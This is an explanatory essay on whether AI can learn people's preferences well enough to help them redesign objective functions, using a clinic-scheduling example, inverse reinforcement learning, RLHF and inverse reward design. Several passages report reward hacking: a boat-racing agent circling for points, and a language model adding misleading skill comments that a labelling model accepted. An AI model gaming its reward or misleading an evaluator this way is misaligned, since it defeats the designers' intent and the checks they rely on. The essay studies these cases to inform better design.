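# Can AI Learn People's Preferences Well Enough to Help Them Redesign Their Objective Functions?

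## Objective functions and what it takes to redesign one

An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, so that a person or a program can choose the outcome that scores highest. A delivery firm's route planner, for instance, may subtract one point for every minute on the road and pick the route with the highest score. When the rule is used to train or direct an AI agent, researchers call it a reward function. People who write such rules tend to leave out some of what they care about, and a program that follows the rule has no other source for what is missing. One way to recover the missing part is preference learning, which estimates an objective function from people's choices, comparisons, answers and other signals. How much an AI assistant can help someone redesign a faulty objective with these methods depends first on what an objective consists of and what kind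 of help the person needs.

### How a goal becomes a score

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define a reward function as a mapping *r* from the set of outcomes to the real numbers. They distinguish the true reward function *r\**, which expresses what the designer prefers, from the proxy reward function *r̂*, which the agent maximises because nobody can write *r\** down exactly. One of their examples is a coding agent that looks after a company's software. Its *r̂* might be the number of unit tests that pass, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. A unit test is a small automatic check on one piece of code. Software that passes its tests usually works, but if the tests miss the part of the program that customers use most, that part can be broken while every test passes.

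Few people can put a number on a whole outcome. The usual method breaks the outcome into features, which are properties that the function can count, and gives each feature a weight, which is how much one unit of it adds to or takes from the score. With *n* features the score is

R(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each *x* is the amount of a feature and each *w* its weight.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) works through the example of a car journey. The designer might begin with a list of wishes, such as avoiding traffic, construction and tolls, and driving smoothly. The designer then keeps asking why each wish matters until more basic aims emerge. Avoiding traffic and construction both make the journey shorter, while avoiding tolls makes it cheaper. Each basic aim then needs something measurable, such as trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars, or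 peak acceleration as a sign of collisions. Last, the designer sets the weights, which determine how many dollars a saved minute is worth. Trip duration is close to the aim itself, but peak acceleration is a weaker measure because a driver can accelerate very gently and still run a red light.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. A drawback of the additive form is that an extra unit of a feature counts the same no matter how much of it there already is. A designer who wants the tenth unit to matter less than the first has to build that into the definition of the feature.

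### Whose objectives, stated and held

People give objective functions to both tools and institutions. A scheduling program receives one as a setting or a line of code, and an organisation receives one as a target. A health authority that tells its clinics to see every patient within five days has written an objective function with a single feature, even if nobody there would use the term. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite SMART goals and OKRs (objectives and key results), two established formats for workplace goals, as evidence that organisations struggled to write down their goals long before AI.

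People also set objectives for their own decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a year's work. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, observes that someone outside a learning system usually specifies its reward, whereas people make up new objectives as they go. He models this as a choice among goals, in which a goal's appeal is the value of pursuing it minus the value the agent already expected, or U = V − V̂. Once the agent has learned exactly what a goal will bring, that goal loses its appeal and another replaces it. The model fits older findings in psychology, such as how quickly people get used to good fortune, though fitting known results is weaker support than correctly predicting new ones. If Gershman is roughly right, an assistant that learned a person's objective last year may now be working from an old one.

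In all these settings, the stated objective is the goal a person has written down or told the system, and the held objective is what the person wants the choice to serve, whether or not they have said it. Accounts differ on whether the held objective is determined by the person's present wants, by the wants they would have after reflection, or by something that takes shape only while they decide. It is also an assumption that a scoring rule can express the held objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several of the most common learning methods and finds that each relies on the premise that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

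### An objective satisfied as written

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can) on the video game CoastRunners. Players race boats around a course and earn extra points by hitting targets along the way. The researchers followed convention and used the game's score as the reward function, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it steered in a large circle, repeatedly knocking down the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

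Circling in the lagoon earned more reward than finishing the race. The researchers' held objective included finishing, but they left it out of the reward function because any human player takes it for granted. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the lagoon had been absent. Reading an objective function is therefore not enough to judge it, because its effect depends on which outcomes are achievable. Omitting a feature does little harm as long as the achievable outcomes hardly differ on it.

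The researchers chose the collection's 26 anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. It does show that the pattern continued beyond game-playing agents. In a case from 2024, one language model had to write programming puzzles that required particular skills, and a second model labelled the skills. The first began to add comments listing skills that its code did not use, and the second included those skills in its labels. Marklund and colleagues argue that an incomplete objective is more dangerous when the agent is more capable.

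### The clinic timetable

In a hypothetical case, a clinic manager tells a scheduling program to minimise waiting. The program can choose from three timetables that differ in the number of days patients wait, in continuity (the share of visits in which patients see their own doctor) and in overtime hours.

| Plan | Days' wait | Continuity | Overtime hours | Score by the stated objective | Score by the fuller objective |
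|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | 10 | −4 | −2 |
| B | 6 | 70% | 6 | −6 | −0.2 |
| C | 9 | 85% | 2 | −9 | −0.9 |

The manager's stated objective has one feature, waiting, with a weight of minus 1 per day. It leaves out continuity and overtime, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. Plan A scores highest under this objective, so the program returns it.

Suppose that on reflection she would accept a fuller objective: minus 1 per day of waiting, plus 0.1 per percentage point of continuity, minus 0.2 per overtime hour. The scores then become:

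- A: −4 + (0.1 × 40) − (0.2 × 10) = −2
- B: −6 + (0.1 × 70) − (0.2 × 6) = −0.2
- C: −9 + (0.1 × 85) − (0.2 × 2) = −0.9

Now B is best. Moving from A to B adds two days of waiting, but it also adds 30 points of continuity, worth 3, and saves four hours of overtime, worth 0.8. Moving from B to C adds three more days of waiting, for benefits worth only 2.3. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best available one, judged by the objective the person holds. If she holds the fuller objective, plan A has a regret of 1.8, which is as bad to her as almost two extra days of waiting.

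The assistant does not know these weights. The manager probably could not state them either, and might recognise them only after seeing which plan scores highest under them. The features are also proxies. The clinic could raise its continuity figure by re-registering each patient with whichever doctor was free, without the doctors knowing their patients any better.

### Inferring, articulating and revising

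Given the same instruction, a more powerful scheduler would search for a fourth timetable with a wait of three days. It would be optimising the stated goal, which means improving the outcome by a fixed rule. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit of such optimisation with a user who asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter image leaves her standard of success unchanged. But if she looks at the drafts and realises that she wants a quiet neighbourhood café, the standard has changed, and a better picture of what she first requested is no use to her.

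The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a different starting point for machines, summarised in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it begins uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. On this view, "minimise waiting" is partial evidence of what the manager wants. An assistant that follows this approach has to infer the objective, help the person articulate it, and help her revise it.

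Inferring an objective means estimating it from evidence the person has already left. For the manager, this could be past timetables, especially any she altered by hand. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) describes a system that forms an objective by observing what a user is doing, then uses it to steer what a language model writes and to shape how the system evaluates drafts. The user can tailor the objective but doesn't have to write one from scratch.

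Articulation means helping the person say what she has not yet said. The assistant might ask the manager what a bad week at the clinic looks like, and she might describe patients who see a new doctor at every visit. Molinaro and colleagues regard inference and articulation as complementary because each misses different things. Inference relies on documents, meetings and messages, which record the past, whereas a goal concerns the future, so a system can explain everything the manager did last year and still fail to infer what she wants next. When people list their own goals, they name what comes readily to mind and often omit things they later recognise as important.

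Revising means changing an existing objective because of what it leads to, as when the manager sees plan A's 40 per cent and decides that continuity has to count. A few wrong weights can be enough to make this necessary. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) took three test reward functions whose true weights were known, each with one feature for every step the agent could take, and added a bonus to three features in each function. The behaviour that scored best under the altered functions ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles under the true ones. The bonuses were chosen to do damage, so the figures don't show how often a real objective goes this badly wrong.

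The jobs often overlap. In *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) propose a framework in which a person and an AI agent search for a solution while a preference model, which encodes the objective, learns from the person. In the clinic, the assistant could use the manager's reaction to a draft timetable both to improve the timetable and to learn something about her weights.

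### What "well enough" could mean

The easiest thing to measure is how often the assistant correctly predicts which of two timetables the manager will choose. But her habits may not yet reflect her considered view. If she has always chosen the shortest wait, the assistant will be right to predict plan A, but the clinic will get the worst of the three plans under the objective she would accept on reflection.

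Another possible test is whether the assistant finds what she omitted. It would pass by bringing up continuity and overtime, which is real progress but does not determine the weights. If continuity had a weight of 0.2 per percentage point instead of 0.1, plan C would win, with a score of 7.6 against 6.8 for B. The weights need not be exact, though. If the other two weights stay the same, B remains the best plan for any continuity weight between 0.04 and about 0.147.

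The most demanding standard is an objective that she endorses and that leads to good outcomes. She endorses an objective when she accepts it after seeing and considering what it leads to. Correctly predicting that she will endorse it is not enough to make her do so. In a thought experiment by Fourati and colleagues, a system foresees that the user will come to prefer the neighbourhood café and produces the picture at once. She may reject it because she has not made the comparisons that would have persuaded her. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study consistent with this, in which Chi and colleagues (2026) found that people followed through more often on goals they had written themselves than on goals an AI system had written for them, although the AI's goals were just as relevant and better worded.

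Endorsing an objective does not guarantee good outcomes, because the figures for each plan are forecasts and the features are proxies. The manager could approve the fuller objective, adopt plan B, and find six months later that patients wait nine days because two doctors have left. Or continuity could reach 70 per cent while patients still complain that nobody knows their history.

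## Choosing what counts as the objective a person holds

Before an assistant can learn the clinic manager's objective, someone has to decide what would make its answer correct. Researchers often skip this step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them rely on preferences instead of defining values. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values. But "preference" can refer to what a person picks, what she says she wants, or what she would want after thinking it over, and these can differ.

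### Four accounts

Each of these accounts gives a different condition for an objective function to be the one a person holds:

- Revealed account: it best explains the choices she has made, allowing for some random error.
- Reported account: it agrees with what she says she wants when someone asks her.
- Reflective account: she would endorse it if she knew the relevant facts, saw what it leads to and had time to think.
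- Formation account: she comes to endorse it in the course of the inquiry, and no complete objective existed beforehand for the assistant to find.

On the revealed, reported and reflective accounts, a person's objective already exists when the assistant starts work, but on the formation account, at least part of it does not yet exist.

### The procrastinator, the disowned prejudice and the change of mind

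Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists ways in which people depart from their own wishes that do not look like random error. One is procrastination. Suppose the manager always writes the rota the night before it is due, though she would rather start a week early. The revealed account implies that she values the delay more than a tidy rota, and an assistant that learned this would help her to delay. The reported account implies that she wants to start early. The reflective account usually matches her report, although she might decide on reflection that waiting is useful because by the last night she knows who is off sick. The formation account adds little, since she already knows what she wants and fails to do it.

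Armstrong criticises cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system tries to serve a reward function that only the person knows. The method assumes that she knows this function and acts to maximise it. When that assumption is false, the method gives the system no way to decide whether to rely on her behaviour or her words. Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that it is impossible to separate a person's biases from her preferences using her behaviour alone.

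Armstrong also considers a person with a prejudice she does not want and may not know about. Suppose the manager tends to give the worst shifts to doctors with foreign names. On the revealed account, the names are part of her objective. On the reported account, they are not if someone asks about her principles, but they may be if someone asks about individual doctors and she describes some as "more flexible". On the reflective account, they are not part of her objective, provided she would be dismayed to see the pattern. Armstrong calls such an influence an unendorsed factor. In his model, something counts as a bias only if the person would at some level agree that it is one.

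If the manager saw the pattern and stood by it, the prejudice would be part of her objective on the reflective account too. Identifying a person's objective does not settle whether anyone should help them pursue it.

It is harder to classify the manager who asks for short waits, sees that plan A gives only 40 per cent continuity and then wants plan B. Her past choices support one objective and her latest choice supports another. Her reports also conflict, though both were sincere. On the reflective account, she would have endorsed the fuller objective all along but lacked the facts. On the formation account, she had no particular weight for continuity until she compared the plans. Both accounts fit what she did, so to choose between them, one would need to know whether a different comparison would have led her to give continuity a different weight.

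### Preferences that take shape when someone asks

*The Construction of Preference* (Paul Slovic, 1995) reviews work showing that people often form a preference in response to a question instead of recalling a stored one, so different questions can produce different preferences. The best-known example is the preference reversal. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, 173 people chose between pairs of gambles, one offering a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a larger prize. Later they put a price on each gamble separately. Of the 173, 127 people (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble. If a single fixed ranking had produced both sets of answers, they would have put the higher price on the gamble they chose.

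*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects related findings. People think better of a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though the probabilities are identical. They also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, but mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, so this finding is weaker evidence about firm preferences. A manager with ten years' experience may have preferences of both kinds. She may be quite sure that a nine-day wait is too long but have only a vague idea of how many days ten points of continuity are worth.

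The vague part can still determine which plan wins. Suppose her choices between timetables imply a weight of 0.1 per point of continuity, but when the assistant asks how many extra days she would accept for ten more points, her answer implies 0.16. With the other weights unchanged, plan B wins at 0.1, but plan C wins at 0.16, by 4.2 to 4.0. The reported account has to specify which question counts, but it gives no basis for choosing one.

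### A feed ranked by engagement and a feed ranked by request

On social media, the revealed and reported accounts conflict on a large scale. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now X. The algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet, for example by replying to it, retweeting it or lingering on it for two minutes, and so treated engagement as a sign of what the user wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

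Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological selection. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their feed.

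One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring roughly twenty tweets per user as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking this way may therefore show people less of what their opponents think.

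In a variant, when a user had rated tweets equally, the researchers put the ones less hostile towards opponents first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the improvement came from the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad, not from anything users had asked for.

The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets per user to draw on, half of them picked for engagement, so it could not show civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained none. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want from political content. But participants gave only a quick yes or no to each of twenty tweets, so the audit does not show what they would endorse if they had thought about how a feed should work.

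### The case against preferences as the target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target, so measuring them better would not solve the problem. A preference only ranks one option above another, without the reason for the ranking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that revealed preferences mix impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and values, with no way to tell them apart.

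Not knowing a person's reasons matters most when circumstances change. Two managers might give continuity the same weight, one because patients like a familiar face and the other because doctors who know a patient make fewer mistakes. If the clinic then introduces shared records that prevent most of those mistakes, only the second manager has a reason to lower the weight. An assistant that had learned the weight but not the reasons would treat the two managers alike.

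A defender of preferences can reply that the assistant should have used finer features, such as mistakes and patients' comfort, instead of continuity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this reply insufficient. Judging whether an action is helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it, which takes reasoning rather than direct measurement. That makes the features harder to build, but it is less clear that it makes preferences the wrong target, since the manager still has to decide how much helpfulness matters compared with cost.

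Their other main objection is that people do not always judge one of two outcomes better or the two equally good. An objective function either scores one outcome higher or scores them the same, and if they tie, a slight improvement to one breaks the tie. But someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find that neither is better, and a slightly higher salary in one of them may not settle it. If so, no single set of weights describes her preferences accurately.

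Yet the paper accepts learned reward functions for narrow decisions, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are often willing to trade one value against another. The clinic timetable is arguably such a decision. An assistant can also work with a range of weights. If the manager can say only that a point of continuity is worth between 0.05 and 0.12, plan B is best throughout the range. If she says between 0.1 and 0.2, either B or C could be best, and the assistant should tell her so. The assistant can then aim at her preferences without treating them as more precise than they are.

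Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to the AI system's social role, negotiated by the people it affects. This is a strong argument in the clinic's case, because the manager's choices affect the doctors who work overtime and the patients who wait. But people negotiating a standard have to say what they want from it, so someone still has to learn about their preferences. And if an assistant substituted a standard for the manager's own judgement on questions that are hers to decide, it would no longer be helping her redesign her objective. The argument is more convincing about the limits on her choices than about what she should choose within them.

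### Objectives formed through interaction

Fourati and colleagues use the word "target" for the standard that makes an outcome count as a success, and distinguish three ways interaction can affect it. Interaction reveals a target if the person already had it but could not put it into words. It refines a target by turning a broad aim into specific criteria. It constitutes a target when it forms or replaces the standard, as when a manager who set out to run an efficient clinic compares several timetables and decides that the clinic exists mainly for people with long illnesses.

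They write the process as G₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Φ(Hₜ), where G is the target, H is the history of the interaction up to round *t*, and Φ turns that history into the next target. The manager's next objective can therefore depend on which plans she saw and in what order, as well as on what she first asked for. One known example is the compromise effect, in which adding an option makes a middle one look more attractive. Plan B is the middle plan on all three features, so a manager who prefers it after seeing A, B and C might have liked it less if the assistant had never shown her C.

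Sceptics can answer that these preferences existed all along and were merely hidden. Fourati and colleagues accept this for revealed targets but not for constituted ones, where the standard itself has changed. A sceptic could also say that Φ is a stable fact about the manager, so a system that knew it could work out where any conversation would take her. But Φ would then give a different endpoint for each history, and the system could know every endpoint without knowing which one was hers. This is a good argument against assuming that a single answer always exists. It does not show how often people's targets are constituted in this way, and the paper reports no experiment. Fourati and colleagues also concede that ordinary changes of mind and poorly expressed wishes can look much the same from outside.

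In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments tied to identity up to abstract values. They also argue that using a system meant to satisfy these preferences changes them. Their proposed system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole course of events, subject to five constraints. It should avoid creating conflict between the layers, leave the person satisfied in retrospect, limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, avoid adding to her factual errors, and keep her options open while it is uncertain what she wants.

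The constraint about looking back judges the course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. A system could meet it by changing her until she approved, so the proposal also limits influence. One weakness of the framework as an argument for the formation account is that it still assumes there is a "true" level of well-being to be found, which the system estimates. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework does not by itself determine which changes in preference count as improvements.

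### By what standard is a new objective better?

Suppose the manager replaces "minimise waiting" with the fuller objective and so moves from plan A to plan B, where patients wait longer. The change is a mistake by the old objective but an improvement by the new one. Any objective gives its highest score to the outcome it would select, so with the same options and forecasts, no replacement can look like an improvement by the standard of the objective it replaces. Judging between two objectives therefore takes a further standard, and the regress problem is that one can then ask what makes that standard right.

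In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to be the one that moves him. One standard based on this distinction is that a new objective is better if it fits the desires the person wants to act on. This works well for the procrastinator and the person who disowns a prejudice.

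It is less clear why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. The manager might want to stop caring about continuity only because the health authority penalises long waits, and one could then ask whether she wants to be someone who gives in to that pressure. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end this series of questions by committing herself decisively to one desire. This explains how people stop asking, but the commitment can still be a mistake.

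Armstrong's model gives higher-order preferences precedence over lower ones and, in practice, stops after a few levels. One of his examples shows why two levels are not enough. Many people would accept the principle that an option they reject should not affect which of the others they pick. Yet a diner may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, so the largest slice affects his choice even though he does not take it. Most people would side with the diner. Armstrong treats this as a still higher preference overruling the principle, but it could equally be described as a particular case correcting a general rule, which would mean that higher-order preferences do not always take precedence.

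Gershman's model of how people choose goals gives this role to a higher-order objective. He accepts that, in a narrow technical sense, any such objective is as good as any other, so he proposes criteria for choosing among them. They include reaching a wide range of goals, moving on promptly once a goal is achieved, and resisting self-deception. The last is needed because any agent free to set its own rewards could make every state infinitely rewarding. A manager could do something similar by setting the target wait at ten days, so that all three plans meet it. In Gershman's model this kind of self-deception fails because a goal is appealing only if it exceeds expectations, and nothing does once everything is rewarding.

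Even so, the model describes which goals attract people, not which goals are worth pursuing. One of Gershman's examples of a freely chosen goal is visiting pubs, which Bruce Masters had done a record 46,495 times by 2014. Gershman also calls the criteria intuitive, so asking why they are the right ones restarts the regress.

One approach is to judge whether the person moved from one objective to the other through a fair procedure, rather than rank the two objectives directly. The manager's new objective would count as better if she had accurate forecasts, saw real alternatives, could reverse her decision, and gave the doctors and patients a say. Parts of this idea appear in the constraints of Kanwal and Tran, the negotiated standards of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and the demand by Fourati and colleagues that people be able to inspect and reverse changes to a target. The choice of procedure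 also needs a justification, and a fair procedure can still lead to a bad objective. The advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about waiting and continuity can often agree that nobody should make decisions based on false forecasts.

For practical redesign, it seems most defensible to combine the approaches, using the manager's choices and reports as evidence, her endorsement on reflection as the standard, and a fair procedure for reaching that endorsement. The regress then matters only where stopping at different points would lead to different plans. If her second thoughts, her colleagues' objections and the corrected forecasts all favour B over A, she can adopt B without settling what ultimately makes it right.

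### The test of success each account implies

| Account | The assistant succeeds if | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed | its objective predicts choices that it has not yet seen | it can predict a procrastinator's delays perfectly |
| Reported | its objective matches her answers, however someone puts the question | features she never thinks to mention |
| Reflective | she endorses the objective with the relevant facts in front of her, and still does when she returns to it | facts that nobody thought to show her |
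| Formation | she endorses the objective after a process with accurate information, real alternatives and the chance to turn back | an equally sound process that would have led her elsewhere |

The formation account is the hardest to test, because it provides no earlier objective to compare with the result. Fourati and colleagues suggest looking for path dependence, in which people who start with similar aims end with different ones after seeing different sequences of proposals. At the clinic, researchers could give a group of managers the same instruction and forecasts, show half plan A first and the other half plan C first, and compare the weights they settle on. Similar weights in both halves would suggest that the managers already held most of the objective. If the weights differed systematically, and each half still endorsed its own after seeing the other's, an assistant could not honestly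 present either set as the objective those managers had held from the start.

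## Inferring an objective from choices and stated goals

An assistant that treats the manager's choices and statements as evidence of her objective needs a rule for how much weight to give each one. In all the commonly used methods, the assistant estimates how likely the manager would have been to act as she did under each candidate objective, then gives more credence to the candidates that make her behaviour likely. Depending on the method, that behaviour can be a choice among all the available options, a choice between two, or the act of writing down an objective.

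### Choices among all the options

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from a person's behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to use IRL to model how people and animals learn and to find reward functions for artificial agents. They pointed out that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of what someone does in every situation. It can also apply to situations nobody has observed, which is why engineers have used it to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

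Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how most researchers later moved to a different assumption, noisy rationality. A noisily rational person usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't, and bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. The probability that she picks option *x* is

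P(x | w) = exp(β R(x; w)) / Σ exp(β R(y; w))

where R(x; w) is the score of *x* under the weights *w*, and the sum runs over every available option *y*. The number β measures how reliably she picks what scores well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time.

With β = 1, if the manager holds the fuller objective, which scores the plans at −2, −0.2 and −0.9, the formula gives her a 10 per cent chance of picking A, 60 per cent for B and 30 per cent for C. If she cares only about waiting, the scores are −4, −6 and −9, and the chances are 88, 12 and less than 1 per cent. Picking B is therefore about five times as likely under the fuller objective. If she does pick B, an assistant that began with even odds between the two objectives would now give the fuller one a probability of 84 per cent.

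### Choices between two options

Developers of large language models rely heavily on comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to score well on it, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual assumption about the judgements is the Bradley–Terry model:

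P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y))))

This is the IRL formula with only two options and β = 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Under the fuller objective, B beats A by 1.8, so the manager should prefer B to A 86 per cent of the time. B beats C by 0.7, which gives 67 per cent.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe how a program fits a reward model to people's answers. For each comparison, the program calculates the probability that the current reward model gave to the person's answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is larger for answers the model rated less likely. The program adds up the losses and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total.

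Suppose the reward model starts with waiting as its only feature and the manager says she prefers B to A. The model assigns that answer a probability of 12 per cent, so the loss is 2.13. With the weights of the fuller objective, the probability rises to 86 per cent and the loss falls to 0.15. The reward models used to train language models replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the whole answer as input, but developers can fit them with the same loss. With a weighted sum, a comparison affects only the weights of features on which the two options differ. If the manager compares a thousand pairs of timetables with equal continuity, the weight on continuity doesn't change.

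### The stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same reasoning to the objective that a person writes down. They assume that the author had certain situations in mind and chose an objective that would produce good behaviour in those situations. In other situations, what she wrote may say little about what she wants. In symbols,

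P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β E[R(ξ; w\*)])

Here *w̃* stands for the weights she stated, *w\** for the weights she holds, and *M* for the situations she had in mind. The symbol ξ is what the program does in those situations when it follows *w̃*, and E is the average over the program's possible behaviour. Under the formula, the higher she would score the outcomes of following a statement in those situations, the more likely she is to make it. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights she probably holds from the statement she made.

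Suppose it is equally likely that the clinic manager cares only about waiting or that she also values continuity at 0.1 per percentage point. She could make one of two statements, each matching one hypothesis, "minimise waiting" or "minimise waiting, and count each point of continuity as 0.1". She says "minimise waiting", and β is 1.

Suppose first that continuity was 60 per cent in every timetable she had ever seen. Both statements would then make the scheduler return the timetable with the shortest wait. Whichever objective she held, she had no reason to prefer one statement to the other, so she had a 50 per cent chance of making either. The odds between the hypotheses therefore stay at 50:50.

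Suppose she had seen plans A, B and C. The short statement would lead to plan A and the longer one to plan B, so her wording matters.

| What she holds | Her score for A, the result of "minimise waiting" | Her score for B, the result of the longer statement | Probability that she says "minimise waiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait only | −4 | −6 | 88% |
| Wait plus continuity | 0 | 1 | 27% |

The probability of "wait only" is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77 per cent. The same two words are good evidence if the manager had compared the three plans, but they are no evidence about continuity if she had never seen it vary. The assistant therefore has to know which timetables she had in mind. Inverse reward design assumes that it does, but a log of past timetables might miss others that she imagined.

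At 50:50 the assistant would still propose plan A, which scores −2 averaged over the two hypotheses, compared with −2.5 for plan B. But it now has a reason to check with her first, since her answer about continuity could change the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be an important use of the method.

They tested it in a simulated grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass and out of the lava. The designer wrote the reward function for a training map of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten about. One robot followed the written reward function literally and would drive straight through lava. The other used inverse reward design, which produced a wide range of possible weights for lava because any of them would have led to the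 same behaviour in training. This robot chose the route that scored best under the worst of those weights, and it entered lava less often.

In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell of the training map, but on the test map one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The robot using inverse reward design headed for cells that both sensors marked as targets. A third version removed the lava feature, leaving the robot with 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method worked about as well as before when the designer's reward function used those measurements directly. When a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, both robots did worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting made it harder for the inverse reward design robot to work out which weights on the raw measurements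 fitted the designer's reward function and how uncertain to be about them.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. No human designer took part, and in the two simpler versions the researchers drew the written reward function at random. The robot's caution can also make it miss good outcomes, because it avoids a pot of gold as readily as lava if the designer mentioned neither. An assistant this cautious might reject every timetable with video appointments because the manager had never seen one.

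*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addresses another weakness. A finished objective shows what its author considers best in the cases she tested, but not how she ranks the options she rejected. In the paper's example, Alice is setting up a flight-booking program. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks a $7 direct flight, but she doesn't notice that she has given overnight flights no penalty, and the program books one the next time.

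In the active version, the program shows Alice a small set of reward functions, chosen to be as informative as possible, and she picks the best one. In one pair, both functions ignore stops but weigh price and overnight travel differently, so one selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but when she picks the second function, the program learns that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid flying overnight.

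Mindermann and colleagues tried this on simulated flights with 20 features and on a navigation task. When each question offered only a few reward functions, as few as five questions were enough for the program to choose better in new environments than it did with ordinary inverse reward design. In many runs it fully recovered the true reward function. However, the simulated users made errors exactly as the method assumes, and real designers may err differently. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If every plan the manager could look at had 60 per cent continuity, her answers wouldn't reveal how much she values continuity, however many questions she answered.

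### Several objectives behind one choice

Suppose the manager chooses plan B over both A and C, and assume for now that she made no mistake. With the weight on waiting fixed at minus 1 per day, at least three quite different objectives fit her choice:

| Value of a point of continuity | Cost of an overtime hour | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
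| 0.07 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −3.05 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −10 | −9.6 | −10.2 |

In the second row she doesn't care about overtime, and in the third she doesn't care about continuity. If *c* is the value of a point of continuity and *o* is the penalty for an hour of overtime, B is the best plan for every pair of values where 30c + 4o is above 2 and 15c + 4o is below 3. Her choosing B repeatedly wouldn't narrow down the values any further.

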